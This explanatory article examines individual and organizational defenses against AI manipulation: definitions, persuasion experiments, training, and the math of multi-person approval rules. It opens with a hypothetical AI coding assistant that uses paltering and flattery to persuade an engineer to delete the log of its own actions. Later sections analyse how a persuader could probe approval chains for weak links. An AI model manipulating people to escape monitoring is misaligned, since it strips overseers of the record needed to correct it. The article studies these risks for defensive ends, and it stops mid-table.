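# Individual and collective defenses against AI manipulation

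## What is being defended: a person's beliefs or an organization's decisions

People ask AI systems for advice about health, money and work, and experiments have found that the answers can change what people believe and do. Defenses against AI manipulation are measures that keep this influence from doing harm. Some try to make individuals harder to fool, through training, warnings or labels on suspicious messages. Others change how a group or organization makes decisions, so that persuading one person is not enough to determine the outcome. Companies, courts and armies developed many of these procedures to guard against human swindlers, flatterers and spies. It is an open question how well they work against an AI system that can talk with everyone at once and never tires.

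Suppose an engineer at a software company has the authority to approve changes to a system that many customers rely on. An AI assistant that writes much of the company's code proposes removing the part of the software that logs the assistant's own actions on the company's servers. The engineer should refuse, because without that log nobody could find out later whether the assistant had done something it shouldn't have. Over an afternoon, the assistant argues that the logging slows the service, that it caused an outage in the spring, and that two other teams have already dropped theirs. It adds that she knows the system better than anyone else in the building and hardly needs a meeting to decide. All of this is true. She approves the change, and it goes live that night.

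Several defenses could have stopped or reversed this change. The company that built the assistant could have trained it not to argue this way, though that doesn't help if the training fails. The engineer could have asked what the assistant's argument left out. A colleague who also had to approve the change could have refused. The deployment software could have rejected any change to logging that lacked the security team's sign-off. An auditor reviewing the week's changes could have had the step restored, though a few days late.

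The engineer's own skepticism and the colleague's veto differ in their unit of defense, the thing a safeguard tries to make resistant to manipulation. This can be one person's judgment or an arrangement among several people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat interface meant to protect individual judgment. It labels the manipulative tactics in an AI system's replies, explains how each may work on the user and names the hidden incentive it may serve, but leaves the user to decide how to respond. A required second approval is instead meant to protect an arrangement among several people, and it does nothing to improve the engineer's judgment.

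### Persuasion, manipulation and two hard cases

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons they can weigh. If the assistant shows the engineer a correct measurement of how much the logging slows the service, and leaves out nothing relevant, it persuades her fairly. If it invents the measurement, or waits until she is exhausted to make its request, it manipulates her.

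Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, draw the line in much the same place in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and deception as the special case that aims at false beliefs. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply when the influencer is a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a web page and keeps whichever raises sales or votes. It may well settle on tricks that people would call manipulative if a human had picked them, even though nobody did. Some philosophers answer that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk does not require a plan. On his account, it is enough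 to influence someone while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons to them. The EU's guidelines on manipulative AI also do not require that any human meant to deceive, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). For the company in the example, intent hardly matters, since the missing log does the same damage either way.

There is no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the proposed definitions into three rough families, each of which has trouble with familiar cases. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses conscious reasoning excludes nagging and guilt trips, because their targets notice them. Defining it as trickery excludes nagging and peer pressure. Defining it as pressure short of coercion includes those cases but excludes Iago's lies to Othello. It is also possible to combine families, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he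 defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. The definition given above is of this type. It covers more cases than its rivals but does not explain what they have in common. Other philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions will work, and Cohen thinks manipulation has no sharp boundary.

The assistant's argument for removing the log falls within this dispute because it contained no false statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines "paltering" as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, and counts it as a form of deception. It differs from lying by omission, which is passive, and from lying by commission, which requires a false statement. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on how language models distort while keeping to the facts, draws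 on research into related techniques: framing a choice, ordering the arguments and choosing how precisely to state a number. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should never try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

But everyone who presents facts selects them. A surgeon describing an operation must mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, and patients are reportedly more likely to agree when they hear about survival. Some defenders of such "nudges" (small, non-coercive influences on a choice) conclude that where some framing is unavoidable, choosing one on purpose cannot be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car but is not therefore entitled to bump a rival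 for a job out of the door just as it closes. This refutes the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't show which selections are manipulative. Even Anthropic's constitution permits some selection. If someone's pet died of a preventable illness, an assistant may tell them that hindsight creates a clarity that was missing at the time, and the constitution treats this as compassionate emphasis rather than deception. That answer presumably differs from the assistant's afternoon of true statements in the impression it is meant to leave and in how much the omitted fact matters to the listener's decision. The engineer can't observe either of these. To know that something important was missing, she would already have to know that this log was the only record.

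Flattery raises a different difficulty, because the praise can be both true and sincere. The engineer does know the system best, and suppose the assistant's remark was sincere, in whatever sense applies to it. Eylon and Heyd (2008) argue in *Flattery* that a compliment can be flattery even when the speaker knows it is true. The flatterer offers it to gain favor and might just as well have offered a false one had that been useful, so the listener learns nothing from it. They compare it to counterfeit money. They also describe an obsequious flatterer, who is partly sincere and wants only attention and appreciation in return. If manipulation is a form of trickery, it is hard to say what the trick is when the praise is true and meant. If manipulation is the exploitation of weaknesses, the praise qualifies because it plays on vanity, whether or not it is true. Anthropic permits appeals to emotion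 that are "accurate and relevant", but this standard helps only a little here, because the engineer's expertise is relevant to whether she understands the change and not to whether she should skip the meeting.

A model's tendency to please or affirm its user is usually called *sycophancy*, and *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) draws on research about human flattery to explain it. The paper distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. A sycophantic answer is defined by its orientation toward pleasing the user, and it may or may not be accurate. Such an answer fits Eylon and Heyd's description of counterfeit praise quite well, whether or not a model can be insincere, because the model would have praised a mediocre engineer too. Eylon and Heyd also warn that a skilled flatterer who never exaggerates may be impossible to detect, in which case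 the only people who are safe are those so suspicious that they cannot accept an honest compliment. This warning applies to every defense that relies on the individual.

These disputes matter in practice because flagging manipulation requires taking a position on them for each message. A rule that every change to logging needs a second approval avoids this problem, because it applies whether the case for the change was honest, manipulative or mistaken. However, it also delays every good change, which is the main reason people waive such rules.

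### A persuaded engineer and a blocked change

With that rule in place, the afternoon goes exactly as before and the engineer still ends it fully convinced, but the change waits for the security team, which rejects it. The company makes the right decision even though nothing protected the engineer's beliefs.

An organization can be manipulated into a bad decision even when the person making it isn't deceived. Rudinow, in a case retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and requests his admission. The psychiatrist is not fooled, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone an officer brings in on those grounds, so she admits him. The man exploited a rule that let the deceived officer's word override the doctor's judgment. The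 political scientist William Riker called this kind of maneuver "heresthetic", the art of "structuring the world so you can win". Anyone who relies on rules rather than individual judgment to defend against manipulation should expect a capable persuader to study those rules.

Akbulut and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm clarifies what protecting beliefs and protecting decisions each achieve. Process harm is the wrong done to a person when someone subverts her reasoning, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when a successful attempt changes what she believes or does, to her detriment. Their definition concerns the individual's own interests, but it can be extended to the interests of a company and its customers. If an engineer is manipulated into submitting a change, a rule that blocks it prevents the outcome harm but not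 the process harm. Her belief may still cause harm later, because she could submit the change again, argue for it to colleagues who trust her, or ask her manager for an exception. Protecting decisions therefore delays the possible harm, and the length of the delay depends on what else the organization does in the meantime.

### Pooling judgment and dividing authority

A group can protect a decision in two ways that are easily confused. It can pool judgment, combining members' opinions by vote or discussion to reach a better verdict. Or it can divide authority, giving each member part of the power to act so that none can act alone.

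A manager who asks six engineers what they think about the log, and then decides as she likes, has pooled judgment without dividing authority. An assistant trying to manipulate the decision has to persuade only her. Two officers who must both turn a key to launch a missile divide authority, but they check only that the order is genuine and aren't asked whether the launch is wise. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict pools judgment and divides authority, since the jurors deliberate together and any one of them can block the verdict.

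Pooling knowledge helps when someone in the group knows something the engineer does not, such as that no other record exists. Dividing authority helps even when the second person knows nothing extra, because the persuader must also get that person to act. It helps much less if that person signs everything without checking it.

A collective check is any arrangement under which persuading one person is not enough to bring about the decision. The manager's poll fails this test. The main kinds, applied to the engineer, are these:

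- Second approval: another person must also approve the change before it takes effect.
- Consultation: the engineer must put the change to colleagues before she decides.
- Vote: a committee decides, and she has one voice in it.
- Professional duty: the rules of her occupation forbid her to approve certain things whatever she has come to believe, and her peers or a licensing board can hold her to them.
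- Outside oversight: someone who does not answer to the company, such as a regulator or an external auditor, can inspect the decision and block or reverse it.

It is doubtful whether consultation belongs on the list. If the decision-maker must ask colleagues but may ignore their answers, persuading her is still enough to get a change made. Consultation becomes a real check only when a colleague's objection sends the change to someone else. Professional duty is also unusual, because she may be alone with the assistant when she decides. Other people are involved earlier, when they write the rule, and later, when they enforce it.

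### Can an arrangement be safer than its members?

One position holds that an organization can be safe from manipulation even if every member can be persuaded. Its defenders point out that a well-designed check forces a persuader to win several people over to the same bad action, and that each further attempt is another chance for someone to notice and raise the alarm. Members also differ in what they know and what they are responsible for, so an argument about a slow service may persuade the engineer who runs it but not the security reviewer. And the organization can set a rule in advance, when nobody is arguing for an exception.

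The other position is that organizational safeguards only move the weakness to the people who run them. The security reviewer has the same kind of mind as the engineer, so an argument that worked on her may well work on him, especially if he hears it from her. People write the rules and can waive them. People who approve forty changes a day stop reading them. On this view, an organization chart mostly shows a persuader whom to talk to, and a company that trusts its procedures may take less care over its staff's judgment than a company without procedures.

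The second position is right that people staff every check, but the weakness isn't necessarily as large there. Persuading a tired engineer at the end of a long conversation is a different task from persuading a reviewer who hasn't seen the proposal before and whose job is to find reasons against it. Whether the difference is big enough depends mostly on whether persuading one member makes the next more likely to be persuaded. Each additional approval multiplies the odds against the persuader if approvals fail independently, but adds almost nothing if they fail together. It also depends on who can grant exceptions and whether the assistant can reach that person too. Both factors vary a lot between organizations.

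### Decisions that belong to one person

All of this assumes that other people have a rightful part in the decision, but many decisions that a manipulator might want to influence are one person's to make. Smith and colleagues mention financial and emotional decisions among the targets of manipulative AI agents, and those usually belong to one person. If a chatbot convinces a man to move his savings into a bad investment, or to stop speaking to his sister, he can do so without anyone's approval. Even in an election, which pools the judgment of millions, each voter decides alone, and the secret ballot exists to keep others from interfering.

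Some personal decisions about money can be checked by others. A couple can require both signatures on a joint account, and a bank can hold an unusual transfer for a day and telephone the customer. These checks work because money passes through institutions. Votes and friendships have no similar point at which to add a check, and few people would want one, because a relative or an official who could veto someone's vote would threaten that person's freedom more than most manipulators do. Checks on decisions also can't prevent the harm of believing something false when the belief leads to no action that anyone could block. In these cases, apart from restraints on the AI systems themselves, people have to rely on their own judgment and any help they choose to ask for.

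## How well individuals resist, and the case for defending structures instead

When a decision is rightfully one person's alone, their judgment is usually the last defense against an AI system trying to change their mind, so it matters how well that judgment holds up. Individual resistance matters inside organizations too. If training could teach the engineer to see through an afternoon of the assistant's arguments, her company would have much less need for a rule that delays every good change.

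The case for putting the effort into structures instead makes three claims:

1. AI persuaders outmatch individual people.
2. Attempts to strengthen individuals bring small or short-lived gains.
3. Arrangements among several people can stop harm that no single person reliably stops.

The case for defending structures combines the claims that AI systems are formidable persuaders, that training individuals does little to protect them, and that structures such as committees resist better. Someone could accept the first claim and still expect training to work, or accept the second and expect committees to do no better. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Recent experiments directly test how persuasive AI systems are, but the evidence on training comes mostly from email fraud and fake news, and the claim about structures rests more on argument and analogy than on data.

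### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI model. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the people who chatted with that persuader and the comparison group.

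| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had most things in their favor. Four of them were world champions. They chose the topics by vote, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 in addition to a bonus for every conversation. They still lost, and in the first two experiments no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

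Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, the debaters wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

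The likely explanation is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at telling which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

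This weakens any defense that depends on the listener, because nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, however skeptical they are. A company could instead require its assistant to make its case in a few short messages, which would take neither training nor a second signature. But that would only bring the AI down to the level of the best humans in the study, who still moved people by nearly ten points.

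The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision some months later. This is reassuring about opinions, but much less so about decisions like the engineer's, where manipulation can succeed if she stays convinced just until the change goes live.

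### Hidden aims and misplaced trust

In those experiments, the persuader argued openly for a position. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. One version of the model was told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards slanted in the same direction.

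The results depended heavily on the topic. On investments, both versions changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to stake bonus money on their choice. On supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. The supplement cards looked like focus-group reviews, which may have made them unusually persuasive. Results from India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a single figure for how manipulable people are would be misleading.

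The tactics themselves explained little of the persuasion. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, and maligning opponents with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt once it is already failing to persuade. Still, someone who learned to spot manipulative language would miss much of what persuaded people here.

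*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with 233 people and hypothetical dilemmas. An assistant with a hidden motive got people to switch to a harmful option in about 60% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones. With a neutral assistant, people switched in 12.8% of emotional cases and either 35.8% or 28.3% of financial ones (the paper's abstract and results section give different figures). Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics made it no more effective overall. More than three quarters of the people who talked to the manipulative assistants called them helpful, and only a minority mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive.

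People might still learn from experience which assistants deserve their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI advisor that the researchers had told which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the advisor always defended the right answer for some participants and always defended the wrong one for others. On the fifth question it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants gave in.

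When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the advisor's record affected how often it won arguments. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the advisor that had always been right won the fifth argument 95% of the time, and the one that had been wrong all four times before won it 61% of the time. When participants in a second experiment didn't learn the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%.

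Students felt unsure about those fifth questions, so giving in was easy. A third experiment used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. With feedback, the reliable advisor talked 67% of students out of the right answer and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. Jones and colleagues also found that students who recognized an advisor's errors couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or acting on instructions to mislead them. Flattery was the tactic most associated with the advisors' success, which fits the earlier worry about praise.

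The engineer's position is closer to the condition without feedback. Software gives some feedback, since a bad change may crash a service within the hour, but removing the log causes no crash. It also removes the record she would have used to find out later that the assistant had misled her.

### The skeptical reading

None of these experiments shows an AI system controlling anyone. An average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale leaves many people's opinions about the same. The effect isn't trivial, since 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. But these were opinions on public policy, and participants lost nothing by changing them. The donations came out of a £1 bonus that people had just received.

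Hackenburg and colleagues also compared persuaders with one another, while the argument for defending structures needs evidence about how well people resist persuasion. A champion debater who lost to an AI system was worse at changing strangers' minds, which is very little evidence about whether anyone could talk that debater into a bad decision. The people being persuaded were paid volunteers with no duty to resist. A professional guarding something she is responsible for can end the conversation, take time to decide, look things up or call someone. For their experiment to work, Jones and colleagues had to tell participants not to consult outside sources, which removed the defense a careful person would use first.

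Some of the results suggest that people differ in how well they resist. In the quiz experiments, people who started out more confident in their answer were harder to persuade, and people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted best. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew the issue well. An engineer with ten years on the system presumably has more of these advantages than a student answering a physics puzzle.

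None of these studies tested a determined professional working in her own area of expertise. But a professional's determination varies, and an AI assistant can wait until it is low. A low average success rate can also understate the risk. Suppose ten engineers each have the power to approve a change alone, and the assistant has a 10% chance of persuading each one. If it can try all ten, and their decisions are independent, it has about a 65% chance of persuading at least one. The case for defending structures therefore requires only that AI systems succeed often enough against people they can choose, which is much more plausible than their being able to persuade almost anyone.

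### What training has achieved against fraud and fake news

Companies have spent years teaching employees to recognize phishing, messages that try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. Two large field studies found that the usual training methods have little effect.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Employees trained after falling for an email did better than those who received no training, but by less than two percentage points. Having recently taken the mandatory annual course made no detectable difference. Most people closed the training page within a minute. Those who finished an interactive lesson did noticeably better, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

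*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one large company. The common kind of training, a page that appears when someone falls for a simulated phishing email, did not make employees more resistant. It may have made them more susceptible, perhaps by giving them a false sense of security.

The same study also has an encouraging result for collective defense. The company gave employees a button for reporting suspicious email. Many individual reports were wrong, but the pooled reports identified new campaigns early, and employees kept reporting throughout the study. One persuadable person among the ten engineers was enough to do the damage, but with this system a few suspicious employees can be enough to protect a company, because the security team can block the message for everyone else.

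It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI manipulation. Clicking on a link takes a second of inattention, while the assistant needed an afternoon, and training might help more when people have time to think. But a phishing email at least contains something false that a trained reader could find. Pooling reports also worked partly because many employees received the same or similar emails. If an assistant makes a different argument to each engineer, the security team has no obvious similarities to look for unless someone reads the conversations side by side.

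Inoculation against misinformation has a better record than phishing training. The idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire in the 1960s. People who see a weakened example of a manipulative technique, with an explanation of how it works, should later be better at resisting the real thing. A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation and forewarning had a moderate effect, about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations.

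Inoculation against misinformation wears off. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2021) reports three experiments with a game in which players practice spreading fake news. The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers kept testing the players, but had largely gone after about two months when they did not. An employer would therefore have to keep paying for refreshers. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed several studies of such games and questioned whether the training works as intended. They concluded that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, true and false, and had not got better at telling them apart. A company whose engineers distrusted every suggestion from an AI assistant would be safer, but would get little use from the assistant.

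### Labels that expose the manipulator's tactics

Smith and colleagues' test of an interface that flags manipulation looks like the best evidence that individuals can be helped to resist it much better. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk choices. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative, along with labels on the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than those of participants without the labels.

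But the labels were accurate because the interface drew them from the manipulative system's own plans, which wouldn't be available outside the laboratory. The system chose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues set it up this way to test the labels separately from the problem of detection. They also tried detection from the text alone. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies by hand and agreed with each other only moderately. An AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs, with scores between 0.010 and 0.106 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people who study manipulation disagree about which replies contain it, a reliable label for everyone else is probably some way off.

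The experiment also had no honest advisor. Everyone who saw the labels was talking to a manipulator and had read a notice that the advisor might be one, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the labels and how much from the warning, or whether people would have become just as resistant to good advice. Adding a group with an honest advisor and a few false alarms would help settle these questions.

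Even so, the result shows that people's susceptibility isn't fixed, because they resisted well once they knew what the other side was trying to do. But individuals can seldom get that knowledge on their own.

### From correcting people to changing their surroundings

Researchers who study accidents faced a similar choice between correcting people and changing the conditions they work in. The psychologist James Reason contrasted two approaches in *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000). In the person approach, managers trace an error to someone's forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and respond with retraining, warnings and discipline. In the system approach, they expect competent people to make mistakes and ask why the defenses around them didn't stop the harm. Reason compared those defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the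 holes in all of them line up.

On the system approach, it is more useful to ask why one engineer's approval could remove the only record of what the assistant did than why the engineer fell for its argument, since somebody was going to sooner or later. The analogy is weaker for manipulation because a persuader, unlike a surgeon who slips, can look for a hole in the next layer of defense. An AI system that works beside the staff all day has plenty of chances to learn who approves quickly and which exceptions nobody questions. Layers that would almost never fail together by accident may fail together quite often when something is searching for a way through.

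Nick Chater and George Loewenstein make a political version of the case in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022). Both are behavioral scientists who had worked on interventions to help individuals choose better. They came to think that these interventions mostly had small effects and drew attention away from the rules and incentives under which everyone chooses. They also observed that industries that regulation would hurt like to promote individual responsibility, as the oil company BP did when it popularized the personal carbon footprint. Similarly, an AI developer that would rather not adopt a policy on how its models persuade people could offer the public a course in spotting manipulation.

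That is a reason to be suspicious of those who recommend individual remedies, but it doesn't show that the remedies are useless. A company can both run a training course and require second approvals. Chater and Loewenstein also write mostly about laws, taxes and public policy, so their examples can't show whether a second approver at a software company would catch a bad change.

The philosopher Neil Levy goes further in *Bad Beliefs* (2022). He denies that people with false beliefs about climate change or vaccines are usually reasoning badly. Nobody can check most of what they believe, so everyone relies on testimony and on cues about whom to trust. Levy thinks this is rational, but it goes wrong when misleading cues, such as fake experts, fill the places where people look for guidance. He therefore wants to clean up the environment in which people form beliefs rather than urge them to do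 their own research, which he thinks often makes things worse.

The quiz experiments fit Levy's account fairly well. The third experiment randomly assigned which students saw the correct answers after each conversation, so the groups had similar abilities, and they faced the same bad advisor. Seeing the answers cut the advisor's success rate from 48% to 21%. An organization can give its staff similar feedback by checking a sample of its assistant's past advice and telling them how it turned out. This structural measure works by improving individual judgment, which suggests that individual and structural defenses are less separate than the argument implies.

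### What structures still need from people

Defenders of "boosting" object that structures don't protect people in enough situations. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) uses the term for interventions that build a person's own competence, such as teaching people to make sense of medical statistics. People can use a skill in situations that no policymaker foresaw. If a chatbot urges a man to move his savings at midnight, nobody else has to approve the transfer, so even a modest skill of his own helps him more than a review committee he has no access to. This objection seems right for private decisions but is weaker for organizations, which can decide in advance which actions need a second person's approval.

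Structures also need competent members. The reporting button worked because some employees could recognize a phishing email, and a company that stopped all training might eventually have nobody who could. Groups that discuss a speaker's honesty have sometimes detected lies better than individuals do, but discussion will not protect the log if nobody in the group knows what it is for.

A third objection is that blaming the system lets people off too easily. If the engineer knows that the company will treat her mistake as a flaw in its procedures, she has less reason to read the next proposal carefully. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason kept blame for recklessness and recommended a "substitution test" for other mistakes. If a colleague with similar training would have made the same mistake in the same circumstances, punishing the individual achieves little.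 The test is fair to the engineer, but if a typical colleague would also have given in to the assistant, so might the second person who has to approve the change.

As a rough calculation, suppose each reviewer gives in 67% of the time, as students did when they faced a trusted advisor in the third quiz experiment. If the reviewers decide independently, a rule requiring two approvals would let a bad change through 45% of the time, and the company would need to require twelve to bring that below 1%. If each reviewer instead gives in 21% of the time, like the students who had seen the advisor fail, three approvals are enough. Quiz answers are a poor guide to how engineers behave, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. The more easily AI systems persuade individuals, the more reviewers a structure needs, so the human weakness used to argue for structures also makes them harder to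 staff.

The argument is a good reason for a company not to let one person remove the log alone, but it doesn't show that a second person would refuse. The calculation depends on reviewers deciding independently, which they don't do if they hear the same case from the same assistant or trust the engineer who has already signed.

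## Requiring more than one person's approval

Armies, banks and software companies all forbid people to take certain actions alone. The best-known safeguard of this kind is the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present for certain actions or in certain places. The US Air Force applies it to nuclear weapons, and expects each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control center, two officers compare the code in a launch order with a code from a safe with two locks, only one of which each officer can open. Both must then turn a key at the same moment, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control center has to do the same before a missile can launch.

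These precautions can stop an officer who wants to launch a missile on his own, but not the US president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. Someone who wanted to talk the United States into a nuclear strike would try to persuade the president rather than the missile crews. A second approval protects only the step that requires it, so a persuader can look for an earlier step that one person controls.

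Separation of duties, a related safeguard, gives different steps of a task to different people. Accountants distinguish four functions: authorizing a transaction, holding the money or goods, keeping the records, and checking the records against what is there. Someone who performs two of these can steal and then hide the theft. Banks separate duties when one employee enters a payment and another releases it, a practice they call "maker-checker" or the "four-eyes principle". In software, the person who writes a change should not also approve or install it.

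Separating duties doesn't guarantee that each judgment is independent. Suppose a fraudster emails a company, posing as a supplier whose bank details have changed. A clerk enters a payment to the new account. A colleague compares the entry with the email, finds that they match, and releases the money. The colleague's check would have caught a mistyped digit or a clerk paying himself, but it missed the fraud because both employees relied on the same false email. The engineer's company had a similar weakness. The assistant wrote the change and the engineer approved it, but she judged it on facts that the assistant had chosen.

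### Multiplying the odds, with and without a common cause

Suppose the assistant has a 20% chance of persuading any given approver to accept the removal of the log. If the company requires two approvals, and they are independent, meaning that persuading one approver doesn't make the other likelier to give in, the assistant succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With five independent approvals, the chance drops to 0.00032, or about one in 3,000. But if any one of the five can approve the removal alone, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Whether five approvers are far safer or far less safe than a single engineer therefore depends on whether the company requires all of them to approve or only one.

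The false email in the payment example is a common cause, a single influence that misleads several people at once. A misleading graph that every approver sees could be another, as could a manager's deadline or an AI adviser that they all rely on. Engineers have a simple way of allowing for this when they estimate how often backup pumps or generators will fail together. Let *p* be each approver's chance of giving in, *k* the number of approvals required, and *b* the share of each person's risk that comes from the common cause. The chance that they all give in is then roughly

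$$bp + ((1-b)p)^k$$

The first term is the chance that the common cause persuades everyone, and the second is the chance that they all give in for separate reasons. With *p* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, two approvers let the bad change through about 8% of the time, twice the rate for independent approvers. A third approver lowers the rate to 6.3%. Adding more people after that barely helps, because the first term stays at 6%.

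The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true figure for AI persuasion could be much lower or higher. But even a small common cause matters a lot when there are many approvers. If *b* is 0.05, five approvers fail together about 1% of the time, roughly thirty times as often as independent approvers would.

A two-approver rule that usually stops a single harmful request may still fail if the assistant can try many times. If it makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 0.56. The attempts could be 20 different harmful changes, or the same change submitted to 20 different pairs of approvers. This calculation doesn't apply to repeating one request to the same two people, who may get irritated and become harder to persuade, or may get tired of saying no.

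### The price in good changes

Approvers also refuse some changes they should accept. If each approver refuses 5% of good changes, requiring two approvals blocks about 10% of good changes, and requiring five approvals blocks about 23%.

In work published in 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out when requiring a second approval is worth this drawback. An earlier version, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), compares two ways of arranging two reviewers who both make mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both reviewers accept it. In a "polyarchy", a project that one reviewer rejects can still be accepted by the other. If each reviewer accepts a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and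 also more bad ones.

The difference between the two probabilities, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the chance that the two reviewers disagree. An organization choosing between the arrangements therefore has to decide whether it would want to go ahead with projects its reviewers disagree about. With the figures above, two approvers would disagree about 9.5% of good changes and 32% of bad ones. If good and bad changes were equally common and mattered equally, a disputed change would probably be bad, and the company should require both approvals.

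Most changes proposed at a software company are presumably fine. If 99 in 100 are good, nearly all the disputed ones are good too, and requiring both approvals is worthwhile only if a bad change does at least 29 times as much harm as a good one does good. The same threshold applies to adding a second approver where there was only one. Removing the only record of what an AI assistant has done probably meets it, but moving a button on a web page doesn't. This is a good argument for limiting the rule to a short list of actions, which also gives staff less reason to resent it.

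A company can also require most, rather than all, of its approvers to agree. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extend their analysis to committees and ask how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should need. The table applies several approval rules to the engineer's company, using the same 20% and 5% error rates and assuming that wrongful refusals are independent.

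| Who must approve | Bad change passes, approvers independent | Bad change passes, 30% of risk shared | Good change blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
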